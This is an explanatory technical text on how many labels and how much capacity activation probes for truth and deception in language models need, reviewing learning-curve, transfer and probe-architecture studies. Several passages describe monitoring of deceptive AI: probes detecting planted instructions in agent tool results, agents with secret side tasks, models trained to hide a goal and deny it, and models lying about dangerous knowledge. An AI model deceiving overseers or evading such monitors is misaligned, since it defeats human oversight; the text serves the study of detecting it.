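The largest set of learning curves for truth probes comes from Wu and Wei (October 2026). They built six datasets, each with up to a million labels. One contains true and false statements, and another contains conversations in which the assistant agrees with a user's true or false claim. A third contains texts labeled by whether they violate a given policy. The other three contain requests labeled by whether they are harmful. The requests are stated plainly in one dataset, wrapped in a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safety training) in another, and hidden in material that an AI agent reads in the last.

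They trained two kinds of probe on 20 models from five families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activation at the final token. CC++ uses every layer at every token, smooths the token scores and takes the highest. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352.

Two formulas describe the results. The first gives the error that remains at the largest number of labels, which Wu and Wei treat as the floor, for a model with $N$ billion parameters:

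$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

For CC++ on truth in the Qwen2.5 family, $A$ is about 0.15 and $\alpha$ is about 0.22, so doubling model size multiplies the floor by 0.86. Across families, this factor ranges from 0.76 for Qwen3.5 to 0.93 for Ministral-3.

The second formula describes how the error falls from chance, 0.5, towards the floor as the number of labels $D$ grows. Wu and Wei tried six common curve shapes. Of those with one adjustable constant, the best fit was one in which the share of the distance still to cover is $D_0/(D+D_0)$. Here $D_0$ is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway. It fell from about 8,200 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to about 240 for the largest, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Replacing $D_0$ with $B/\sqrt{N}$ gives

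$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

with $B$ about 3,400. A model four times as large therefore needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance.

Qwen2.5-7B has 7.6 billion parameters, so its error floor is $0.15 \times 7.6^{-0.22} \approx 0.096$, and $\sqrt{N}$ is about 2.76, with $N$ in billions. With 1,000 labels, the fraction of the gap between chance error (0.5) and the floor that remains is $3{,}400/(3{,}400 + 2{,}760) \approx 0.55$. The error is then $0.096 + 0.404 \times 0.55 \approx 0.32$.

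| Labels | Share of the distance left | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The first tenfold increase in labels cuts the error by 0.18, the second by 0.04 and the third by less than 0.005. Collecting more labels would therefore be well worth the effort if you had 1,000 and an error of 0.32, but not if you had 100,000 and needed an error of 0.05.

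The measured curve was somewhat worse than this. By the formula, the 7B model should reach an error of 0.15 with about 8,000 labels, but it needed 16,000. The formula also puts its floor just under 0.10, and the measured error never got that low. The labels that CC++ needed on truth show how uneven the real pattern is:

| Qwen2.5 model | Labels for error 0.20 | Labels for error 0.15 | Labels for error 0.10 |
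|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 310,000 | – | – |
| 1.5B | 11,000 | 200,000 | – |
| 3B | 3,100 | 8,500 | – |
| 7B | 6,200 | 16,000 | – |
| 14B | 2,100 | 3,700 | 17,000 |
| 32B | 4,700 | 6,800 | 9,900 |
| 72B | 480 | 790 | 2,900 |

A dash means a million labels were not enough. No model reached 0.05. The 14B model reached 0.20 with fewer labels than the 32B model but needed more to reach 0.10, so a ranking by sample complexity can depend on the tolerance.

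The formulas predict the floor more reliably than the whole curve. Wu and Wei fitted them to the smaller models in a family and predicted the error for the next size up. At the largest label count, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 47% over whole curves.

Learning curves from smaller models can still help in choosing between more labels and a larger model. Wu and Wei tested rules for predicting which option would reach a target with the smaller product of parameters and labels. In 45 cases where one option's product was at least twice the other's, the formulas that used smaller models' curves chose correctly 33 times. Switching to a larger model once the current curve had flattened was right 26 times, and extrapolating only the current model's curve was right 18 times.

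### What a floor can contain

A floor in the learning curve means that more labels of the same kind no longer reduce the error, but it doesn't identify the cause. There is good evidence that much of the floor in these experiments comes from the model. Wu and Wei probed OLMo-3 7B at several points during its own training, always with the last-token probe and a million labels, so that only the model changed. The error was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.111 in the released model. The test statements also include many obscure people and works, because the sampling covered all levels of fame, and larger models probably encode facts about more of them.

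The error floor also depends on the probe. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the last-token probe's error at a million labels was 0.08 higher than CC++'s. A floor measured with one probe is therefore an upper limit on the error due to the activations.

Some of the floor may come from the probe failing to transfer to new types of fact. Wu and Wei divided the truth data by relation, so the training and test statements come from the same database but state different types of fact. For example, only the test set includes statements about who is married to whom and what language a film was made in. If a probe's direction fits the training relations slightly better than the test relations, more labels on the training relations won't remove the difference.

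Wrong labels probably explain little of the probe's error. The labels come from a table of facts, some of which are bound to be wrong. But on the same task, the last-token probe reached an error of 0.036 on a version of Qwen3.5-27B. Random mistakes in the test labels would have limited that probe too, so they can't account for much more than 0.036 of the error on any model.

### Where the simpler probe wins

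With few labels, the last-token probe beat CC++ at every size of Qwen2.5. At 32 labels, its lead reached 0.28 AUROC on the largest model. CC++ overtook it at around 10,000 labels on the three largest models and around 30,000 on the four smaller ones.

Wu and Wei could predict where the curves would cross. They fitted the formulas to the five smallest models and extended them to the 32B one. The prediction was that the last-token probe would be better below 9,300 labels and CC++ above. The measured curves crossed at 9,100. (For the last-token probe they added a constant to the formula, because its error falls more gradually.)

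The last-token probe gets halfway to its floor with far fewer labels than CC++. On the 7B model, it takes about 100 labels, compared with about 2,100 for CC++. Progress is slower after that for both probes. According to the fitted curves, getting 90% of the way takes about 3,600 labels for the last-token probe and 19,000 for CC++, which are about 36 and nine times their respective halfway numbers.

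The two probes differ in both training method and input, so the crossing isn't due to capacity alone. Wu and Wei found the same pattern in a narrower comparison of two probes on a single layer. One used only the last token, and the other learned how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. On the 7B model, the last-token probe was better by 0.057 with 100 labels and worse by 0.040 with 10,000.

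Comparing probes on too few labels can make an overly simple probe look adequate, because with little data a more flexible probe's higher estimation error outweighs its lower approximation error. On the 32B model, the simple probe, which reads one layer and one token, does better with 1,000 labels, but the larger probe does better with 100,000. The first result shows only that 1,000 labels are too few to train the larger probe, not that one layer and one token are enough.

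The final gap between the two also depends on the model's size. With a million labels, CC++ led by 0.08 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. When labels are plentiful, reading every layer and token therefore adds little on large models, though it still helps on small ones.

### More labels or more kinds of label

A learning curve usually shows the effect of adding labels of the kinds already in the training set. Adding new kinds can have a very different effect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, asked whether a single linear boundary could separate a model's correct and incorrect answers on every task. They first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe's accuracy was 82% on held-out TruthfulQA questions but 54% on eight other datasets,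 where asking the model whether an answer was correct scored 63%.

They then trained on 41 datasets and tested on tasks absent from training. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and ten labels per dataset worked about as well as 800. About 400 labels from 41 datasets thus generalised much better than a training set drawn from TruthfulQA alone, probably because features that coincide with truth in one dataset often don't in another, so variety reduces aliasing. But guessing gives 50%, so a probe with 70% accuracy is still far from a universal truth probe. The result supports a direction that is partly shared across datasets.

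Liu and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Wu and Wei, whose probes kept improving for tens of thousands of labels, because the two studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues tested on unfamiliar tasks, where the variety of the training data limits the score and extra labels of the same kinds soon stop helping. They also used simple linear probes, and Wu and Wei's last-token probe gets halfway to its floor with about 100 labels on a model of similar size.

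Checkervarty tested when variety matters. It used conversations written by language models to train probes for three concepts other than truth: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each concept covers four or six kinds of conversation. For instruction following, one kind tests for unjustified refusals and another for replies that ignore a newly supplied document. The study measured the half-gain size, the number of samples that gives half of the total improvement in AUROC.

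The typical half-gain size was 22 samples for the first two concepts and 164 for instruction following. The individual kinds weren't much harder to learn, since a probe trained and tested on a single kind needed only 7 to 11 samples. The concepts differed in how well examples of one kind substitute for examples of another. When Checkervarty removed the tested kind from the training set, the remaining kinds still gave 95% of the improvement for high-stakes situations but only about two thirds for instruction following.

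You can estimate this before collecting a large dataset. Train a probe on one kind, test it on the others and call the average AUROC $T$. If there are $K$ kinds, a mixed training set needs about $R$ times as many samples as a single kind would, where

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

If training on one kind is enough for all the others, $T$ and $R$ are both 1. If the probe does no better than chance on the others, $T$ is 0.5 and $R$ equals $K$, so you have to label each kind separately.

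| Concept | Kinds | Transfer AUROC | $R$ from the formula | $R$ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 4 | 0.98 | 1.1 | about 1 |
| Harmful replies | 4 | 0.86 | 1.8 | about 2 |
| Instruction following | 6 | 0.80 | 3.0 | about 5 |

On real conversations, the formula gives 5.1 for instruction following, and the measured value was 4.7. For single test sets, it is usually accurate to within a factor of two. It would need care with truth probes, because their predictions can invert on new kinds of statement, such as negated ones. $T$ then falls below 0.5 and the formula gives more than $K$, which makes no sense as a budget. An inverted result is better treated as a sign that the probe needs labels of that kind, whatever the formula gives.

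The study also found that probes trained on generated conversations of the kind being tested levelled off at an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.96, and adding more data did not help. Probes trained on real conversations of the same kind reached 0.99 to 1.00. These higher scores show that the activations contained the information, so the generated text must have differed from the real text in a way that made the probes perform worse.

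In one case, adding training data made the probes worse. They were trained on text from one generator, which was given only the definition of instruction following and not the kinds of conversation in the test. Their AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 samples to 0.71 with 590. The extra samples probably fit the probes more closely to features of the generated text that didn't carry over to the test conversations.

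The balance between the two classes also matters. Someone monitoring a model for lies may have thousands of honest answers and only a handful of known lies. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, simulated this imbalance on spam emails and on MASK, a benchmark with prompts that pressure a model to contradict what it said when asked neutrally. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on all the available negatives instead of an equal number raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007. These are averages over the five best probes tested, so a typical probe may gain less.

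Tyagi and Heimersheim asked a language model to write more examples of spam, the rare class, based on the few real ones. Doubling the spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by ten or twenty lowered performance, apparently because the probes began to learn the generator's style. When one class is scarce, the learning curve should plot error against the number of examples in that class, because a plot against the total number of labels would hide these effects.

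### How many labels a comparison needs

Much of the diagnosis consists of comparing two probes, and a small difference between them may be due to chance. The usual check for accuracy is McNemar's test, which looks only at the test items where exactly one of the probes is right. If probe A alone is right on $a$ items and probe B alone on $b$, the test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

and treats a value above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. Suppose A scores 85% and B 83% on 1,000 statements. If they split 40 to 20 on the items where they differ, $\chi^2$ is 6.7 and the difference is significant. If they split 110 to 90, it is 2.0 and the difference could easily be chance, although the two accuracies are the same as before.

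The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. A standard approximation for the number of test items needed to reach that power is $7.8\,q/d^2$, where $d$ is the difference in accuracy and $q$ is the share of items on which only one probe is right. With $d = 0.02$ and $q = 0.1$, that is about 2,000 items. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many. The two statements in a contrast pair aren't independent, so paired data may need a different number.

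This covers the test set. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a method for the training set:

1. Train both probes on a small pilot dataset and measure the difference in accuracy.
2. Take a formula from learning theory that limits how far a trained probe's accuracy can be from the best possible, given the number of labels.
3. Find the number of labels that brings this limit down to half the pilot difference. Neither probe's accuracy should then move far enough to reverse the ranking.
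4. Check by simulation that the test set gives a power of at least 0.8.

For a logistic regression on activations with 768 numbers, the third step gives about $384/d^2$ labels, where $d$ is the pilot difference. That is about 22,000 labels for a difference of 0.13 and about 960,000 for a difference of 0.02.

The formula is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a guarantee. It depends on the number of probes the weights could define, which Zhu and colleagues calculate by multiplying the $2^{32}$ values that one weight can take by the number of weights, 769. The correct count is $2^{32}$ raised to the power 769. With that count, the recommendation for a difference of 0.13 would be about 8 million labels, which is useless in practice.

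Their experiments suggest that even the smaller figure is more than needed. When they compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with a deliberately damaged copy, about 1,000 training labels were enough for a power of 0.8, while the method recommended 17,000 to 50,000. A comparison with a smaller difference needed about 16,000, and the recommendations ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million depending on the pilot. If the pilot difference is small, the recommendation is very unstable because it depends on the square of that difference, which is mostly noise.

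Adding labels may sometimes reveal no difference between two probes. Zhu and colleagues compared logistic regression with a small neural network on detecting swapped words. In pilots, the two probes differed by only 0.007 to 0.022, and the method called for up to 7.8 million labels. With about 65,000 training and 16,000 test examples, the probes were still indistinguishable, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the comparison had "collapsed". Such a result shows that any difference is small, though not necessarily zero. That is often enough for a diagnosis, since a change that adds less than one percentage point won't fix a probe that is ten points short.

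### What the shape of the curve suggests

A flat, high curve is the hardest to interpret, because a curve can also be flat before it starts to fall. By the second formula, CC++ on the smallest Qwen2.5 model has an error of 0.50 with 32 labels, 0.48 with 320, and 0.18 with a million. A plateau near chance is therefore weak evidence that more labels won't help, unless it extends over thousands of labels or a simpler probe shows the same plateau.

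Fitting a formula to a short curve doesn't solve this problem. Checkervarty found that when a curve was still climbing at its largest size, a formula that rose slowly to a high plateau fitted about as well as one that soon levelled off at a lower plateau. For a third of the curves, the largest plausible half-gain size was more than ten times the smallest.

It is best to plot two curves from the same training runs, one for held-out data from the training distribution and one for the data you want to use the probe on.

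| Shape | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Still falling at the largest count | Too few labels. Collect more, or predict the floor from smaller models. | The later labels include new kinds of statement, so variety is helping and not number. |
| Flat and high | More labels of this kind won't help. The probe may be too simple, its training may have stopped early, the labels may be wrong, or the model may lack the information. | The curve hasn't started to fall yet, the weight penalty is too strong, or the training text is generated and the test text is real. |
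| Flat and low on the training kind, high on the target data | The labels don't single out truth. Add new kinds of statement. | The target activations lack the information at this layer, which a ceiling probe would show. |
| Falling on the training kind, rising on the target data | The probe is learning a feature that works against truth on the target data. | Chance variation between draws, or a shifted threshold if the plot shows accuracy and not AUROC. |

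## Testing whether the probe is too simple

A learning curve that flattens too high may mean that the probe can't express the boundary between true and false statements. Training a larger probe on the same labels tests this. A larger probe can either compute a more flexible function of one activation or read more activations. Only the more flexible function tests whether the model encodes truth in a form that a linear probe can't read. If reading more activations helps, the information may just have been at another token or layer.

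### More flexible functions of one activation

Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it fails when the meaning of one input depends on another. Suppose a layer stores two numbers for each statement. The first, $h_1$, is $+1$ if the statement is affirmative and $-1$ if it is negated. The second, $h_2$, is $+1$ if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and $-1$ otherwise.

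| Statement | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on these four statements, whatever its weights. The product $h_1 h_2$ separates them perfectly. A quadratic probe can compute this product because it adds a term for each pair of numbers in the activation:

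$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + h^\top W h + b$$

A small neural network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), can do it too. It computes several weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and takes a weighted sum of the results:

$$\text{score} = w_2 \cdot \max(0,\; W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Four hidden units are enough here. The sum $\max(0, h_1+h_2) + \max(0, -h_1-h_2) - \max(0, h_1-h_2) - \max(0, h_2-h_1)$ is $+2$ for both true statements and $-2$ for both false ones.

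The extra capacity helps only if a linear probe can't fit the training labels. With affirmative statements alone, $h_1$ is always $+1$, so a linear probe that reads $h_2$ classifies every statement correctly. An MLP can also fit these statements without learning the product $h_1h_2$, so it can fail just as badly on negated statements.

A probe can also use several directions instead of one. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found that true and false statements separate along one direction when affirmative and along a different one when negated. Both directions lie in a two-dimensional subspace. A subspace probe computes the coordinates of the activation $h$ in that subspace, $V^\top h$, where $V$ has one column per direction, and classifies those coordinates.

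A linear classifier on the subspace coordinates $V^\top h$ is still an ordinary linear probe, because its weighted sum $u \cdot (V^\top h)$ equals $(Vu) \cdot h$, which is a probe on $h$ with weights $Vu$. The subspace restricts which weights the probe can have, which may keep it from fitting accidental patterns in wording. Finding the subspace requires labels on both affirmative and negated statements.

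### Reading more tokens and layers

An attention probe reads every token and learns which ones matter. One set of weights, $q$, determines how much each token counts, and another, $v$, scores its content:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t) + b$$

Suppose $q \cdot h_t$ is 0, 0 and 2 for three tokens, and $v \cdot h_t$ is −1, 0.5 and 3. The tokens get weights of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and with $b = 0$ the score is about 2.3. A plain average would give 0.8. Wu and Wei's CC++ takes only the highest token score, which is a cruder way to find the token that matters.

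To read several layers, a probe can join their activations into one long vector and compute $\sum_\ell w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b$, or average the scores of separate probes. These designs differ greatly in size. For a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the counts are:

| Probe | What it reads | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One layer, one token | 4,097 |
| MLP with 256 hidden units | One layer, one token | 1.05 million |
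| Quadratic, unrestricted | One layer, one token | 8.4 million |
| Attention | One layer, all tokens | 8,193 |
| Linear on six joined layers | Six layers, one token | 24,577 |

The attention probe is much smaller than the MLP, but it can use information from tokens that the MLP doesn't receive. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) points out that in "Boston is in the US." the truth of the statement is settled at "US". A probe on the full stop, however complex, works only if the model copies the result there, while a linear probe on "US" may work even if it doesn't. A fair test of capacity therefore compares probes on the same tokens and layers.

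### Linear probes against MLPs on one activation

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, made this comparison for truth. The study gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a prompt followed by a correct or incorrect answer, and trained a linear probe and an MLP on the answer's last token at every layer. These are the AUROCs at the best layer, as ranges over the three models:

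| Dataset | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.904–0.915 | 0.908–0.925 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921–0.960 | 0.927–0.959 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions with a supporting text) | 0.997–0.998 | 0.998 |
| Synthetic (capitals, elements, authors, planets) | 0.998–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |

The two probes differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But HaluEval and the synthetic set leave no room for improvement, and they may not be good tests of truth. On HaluEval, a measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention scored 0.87 to 0.94, which suggests that probes can rely on a shallow cue. The synthetic set draws 400 items from 78 facts, so many facts recur and a probe can memorise them.

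TruthfulQA and FEVER are more informative, but each had only 280 training items. A linear probe with 4,097 parameters can fit almost any labelling of 280 points, so both probes could fit the training data perfectly. The MLP may need far more labels to outperform the linear probe, as Wu and Wei's larger probe did. The test sets had 80 items each, which gives an AUROC of 0.91 a standard error of about 0.03. The twelve near-ties make a large gain unlikely for probes trained on a few hundred labels, but they are weak evidence about what an MLP could find with 100,000.

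On the synthetic data, the MLPs and the linear probes both ranked the statements almost perfectly, but the MLPs were 97.5% to 99.2% accurate and the linear probes 91.3% to 96.3%. Most of that gap came from the linear probes' cut-off of 0.5 rather than a lack of capacity, so comparing accuracy alone would have been misleading.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger probes did worse. The probes detect whether the latest tool result given to an AI agent contains planted instructions, which is a property of the input rather than whether a statement is true. The attacks, system prompts and task environments used for testing were all absent from training. Averaged over four layers, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.964. Joining three neighbouring layers lowered it to 0.956, and an MLP with shortcut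 connections between its layers scored 0.897.

Dong and colleagues conclude that extra nonlinear capacity doesn't help with this task, but their data can't show why it made performance worse. The larger probes may have fitted details of the training attacks that didn't generalize. They also used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as the linear probe, so some may have trained badly.

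### More flexible probes on new kinds of lie

If a probe fails on new kinds of data, a more flexible one might find a boundary that works everywhere. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this idea on deception, where a model's reply contradicts what it believes. They trained on data that included 1,000 examples from a collection of honest and deceptive chat replies. They tested on four other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows how to do something dangerous. The scores below are averages over the four test sets and two layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B:

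| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | 0.47 |
| Two-dimensional subspace | 0.48 |
| Quadratic | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression on a follow-up question | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression on a follow-up question, trained on the test set's own kind of lie | 0.93 |

The probes in the last two rows differ only in their training data. Both are linear, and both read the activation after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with "No" already filled in as the answer. Changing the training data raised the AUROC from 0.41 to 0.93, while changing the architecture never moved the average by more than 0.07. A linear probe was flexible enough for each kind of lie, so the failure came from the training data.

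The averages hide large differences between test sets. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.84 on one test set and 0.13 on another, where it ranked most lies below most honest replies. On a second model, Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe captured less information than the linear probe about denials of dangerous knowledge, even though its AUROC was higher (0.54 compared with 0.35). An AUROC of 0.54 is close to guessing, while the linear probe would score 0.65 with its sign flipped. The quadratic probe scored higher only because its ranking was no longer inverted.

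Moustafa and colleagues also trained a linear probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. If a single direction held all the information, the score should drop sharply. On the test set where logistic regression worked best, it fell only from 0.76 to 0.74 at the early layer and from 0.84 to 0.82 at the later one. They take this as a sign that the signal is spread over several directions, though it could still be linear.

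Results on truth are similar. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained to detect correct answers on different tasks had little in common. When training pushed the classifiers to use only a few of the activation's numbers, those for different tasks used almost entirely different ones. Combining several probes didn't make them transfer to other tasks. This is likely because activations from different tasks form separate clusters, so a boundary that separates correct from incorrect answers in one cluster may not do so in another.

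### Separating capacity from input

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared four architectures with far more data. They trained on about 153,000 conversations to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Such statements can happen to be true, so this target is related to truth but differs from it.

All four probes read six layers. The linear and MLP probes read a single token, score each layer separately and average the scores. The covariance and axial probes read every token of the last exchange between user and assistant. The covariance probe compresses each token's activations to 64 numbers and classifies the text using the averages of these numbers and how they vary together. The axial probe is a small transformer that applies attention across tokens and then across layers.

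One of the tests used AI agents that had secret side tasks. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested. They filled in "Yes" and "No" as answers and compared the probe's scores for the two. On the largest agent, Kimi K3, the results were:

| Probe | Tokens read | Adjustable numbers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One | 43,000 | 0.89 |
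| MLP | One | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Covariance | All of the last exchange | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | All of the last exchange | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

Probe error falls from 0.11 with the linear probe to 0.02 with the covariance probe. The MLP reads the same activations as the linear probe, so its 0.05 reduction in error comes from greater flexibility. The covariance probe reduces error by another 0.04 with half as many parameters as the MLP, so its size can't explain the improvement. The improvement probably comes from reading more tokens, although the covariance probe also combines them nonlinearly.

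On every larger model except Kimi K3, the four architectures were within 0.05 of each other, even with 153,000 labels. In a different test, where a hint pressured the model to give an answer it didn't believe, the two probes that read many tokens consistently beat the two that read one. So reading more tokens helped in more of these tests than making the function more flexible did.

A large probe should also beat the model's own answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, including seven from Cooney's study, where probes had done badly. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, and on five of the models it reached 0.904 to 0.997. But the model's own margin between the two answers to a follow-up question had a median AUROC of 0.913. That margin is a linear probe, so the axial probe's flexibility added nothing on a typical model in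 this group.

### A third class instead of a curved boundary

A probe can also be too simple because it has too few classes. A two-class probe gives a confident "true" or "false" even when the statement places a fictional city in a fictional country. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third class, "neither", and built examples from invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

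Their probe, sAwMIL, reads all tokens but remains linear. Training has three stages:

1. Fit a linear classifier to whole sentences, so that at least one token in each sentence of the target class scores high.
2. Relabel the tokens. A token counts as positive only if it is among the highest scorers and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
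3. Fit a new linear classifier to the relabelled tokens.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one classifier for each of the three classes and converted the three scores into probabilities. The resulting probe, sAwMIL, transferred to new topics better than any other probe they tested. A three-class linear probe on the last token performed about as well on the kind of data it was trained on, but transferred less well. The gains therefore came from the extra class and the extra tokens. They leave open whether a nonlinear probe would do better.

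They also report that the "true" and "false" directions are not opposites, and conclude that truth and falsehood don't lie on a single axis. The training setup alone could produce this result. Suppose true statements sit at $(1, 0)$, false ones at $(-1, 0)$ and invented ones at $(0, 1)$. Truth and falsehood are then opposites on the horizontal axis. Their classifier, a support vector machine, picks the direction with the widest gap between one class and the other two. This direction is $(1, -1)$ for "true" and $(-1, -1)$ for "false". The two are perpendicular because each classifier must also separate its class from the invented statements. A probe may also recognise "neither" statements just by the unfamiliar words in their invented names.

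### When a large probe learns the task itself

A flexible probe can score well by working out the answer from other information in the activation. Suppose a model stores the two numbers in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" as $a$ and $b$, but never compares them. A linear probe can classify every "larger than" statement correctly by computing $a - b$. It fails when the dataset also includes "smaller than" statements, because those are true when $a - b$ is negative. An MLP can learn from the labels to reverse the sign for "smaller than", and would then classify both kinds of statement perfectly even though the model never represented the truth of either.

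This risk is smaller for facts about the world, because a probe tested on new cities can't have learned from its training labels that Mâcon is in France. The risk is greater for arithmetic, logic and negation, because a probe can learn a general rule and apply it to new examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The language model can't have represented these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the words. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

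$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A control task for truth probes could use a coin toss to choose a label for each of 100 cities, with every statement about a city getting that city's label. The same cities must appear in training and test, because a probe can only guess the label of a city it hasn't seen. Suppose a linear probe memorises the labels of 20 cities and guesses the rest. Its control accuracy is $0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.5 = 60\%$. An MLP that memorises 80 labels scores $0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.5 = 90\%$.

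| Probe | Accuracy on truth | Accuracy on control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88% | 60% | 28 points |
| MLP | 91% | 90% | 1 point |

The MLP's three extra points on truth are weak evidence of nonlinear encoding, because the MLP could have gained them by memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that popular MLP probes had low selectivity. Dropout, a common method of limiting overfitting, did little to improve it, but some other restrictions did. Even a highly selective probe could have learned the number comparison above, because learning that rule doesn't require memorising and so the control task would not detect it.

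Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to preferring simple probes at all. They hold that probing should measure how much information the activation contains about a property. Let $T$ be the label, $H(T)$ its uncertainty in bits, and $L$ a probe's average loss on new data, also in bits. Then

$$I(T; h) \;\ge\; H(T) - L$$

If half the statements are true, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A linear probe with a loss of 0.4 bits shows that the activation contains at least 0.6 bits about truth, and an MLP with a loss of 0.3 bits shows at least 0.7. On this view, the best probe is always the one with the lowest loss, and a restricted probe only underestimates the information.

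The inequality correctly bounds how much information the activations contain, but a truth probe is meant to show what the model has worked out. The text "17 × 24 = 408" determines whether the equation is true, so the first layer's activations contain that information before the model has multiplied anything, and a large enough probe could do the multiplication itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept that processing a sentence can't add information about it. Testing what the model has worked out therefore requires measuring how easily a probe can extract the answer, either by limiting the probe's capacity or by counting the labels it needs.

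Another test is to change the activations and measure the effect on the model's output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation just before the final word along each probe's "true" direction, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random ending. In units of the residual standard deviation, the effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL and 0.16 for the difference between class averages. If shifting along a direction changes the output in this way, the model probably uses that direction. The test is simplest for linear probes, because an MLP has no single direction to shift along.

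### A sentence that every probe gets wrong

Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe, whatever its capacity, can classify every statement correctly. For any probe, a counterexample is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is false if the probe outputs "true" and true if it outputs "false", so the probe is wrong either way. More labels or a nonlinear architecture can't help, because the argument depends only on the probe's output.

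A probe that outputs scores between 0 and 1 can score some self-referential sentences consistently. For "This sentence is not true", a score of $x$ is consistent if $x = 1 - x$, which gives 0.5. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5", because a score below 0.5 makes the sentence true and any other score makes it false. Adding a "neither" class doesn't solve the problem either. If a probe labels "This probe does not label this sentence true" as "neither", the sentence is true and the label is wrong.

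Jansma tried the attack on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe classified 34 of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly, but its scores on the attack sentences showed no clear pattern. It also classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so a sentence can refer to itself and still be classifiable.

The argument implies very little about ordinary statements. "Paris is in France" doesn't mention the probe, and a probe could classify every such statement correctly without contradicting the argument. The argument therefore can't explain an error floor on statements about cities or films. Each attack sentence also targets one particular probe, and a different probe can classify it correctly. Nor is the argument specific to activations, since it applies equally to any text classifier and to a person answering aloud. Jansma agrees that truth probes are useful and compares the situation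 to mathematics, where mathematicians have kept working despite similar limits on provability.

### Interpreting a gain, a tie or a loss

If a larger probe does better than the old one on new facts when both read the same activations, that is evidence that the old probe was too simple. The improvement should appear in AUROC, not only in accuracy at a fixed cut-off. The evidence is stronger if selectivity stays high and the larger probe does no better than the old one on a copy of the model with random weights. If the larger probe also reads more tokens or layers, the improvement shows only that the old probe lacked useful input. Training a linear probe on the larger input then shows how much of the improvement requires a nonlinear function.

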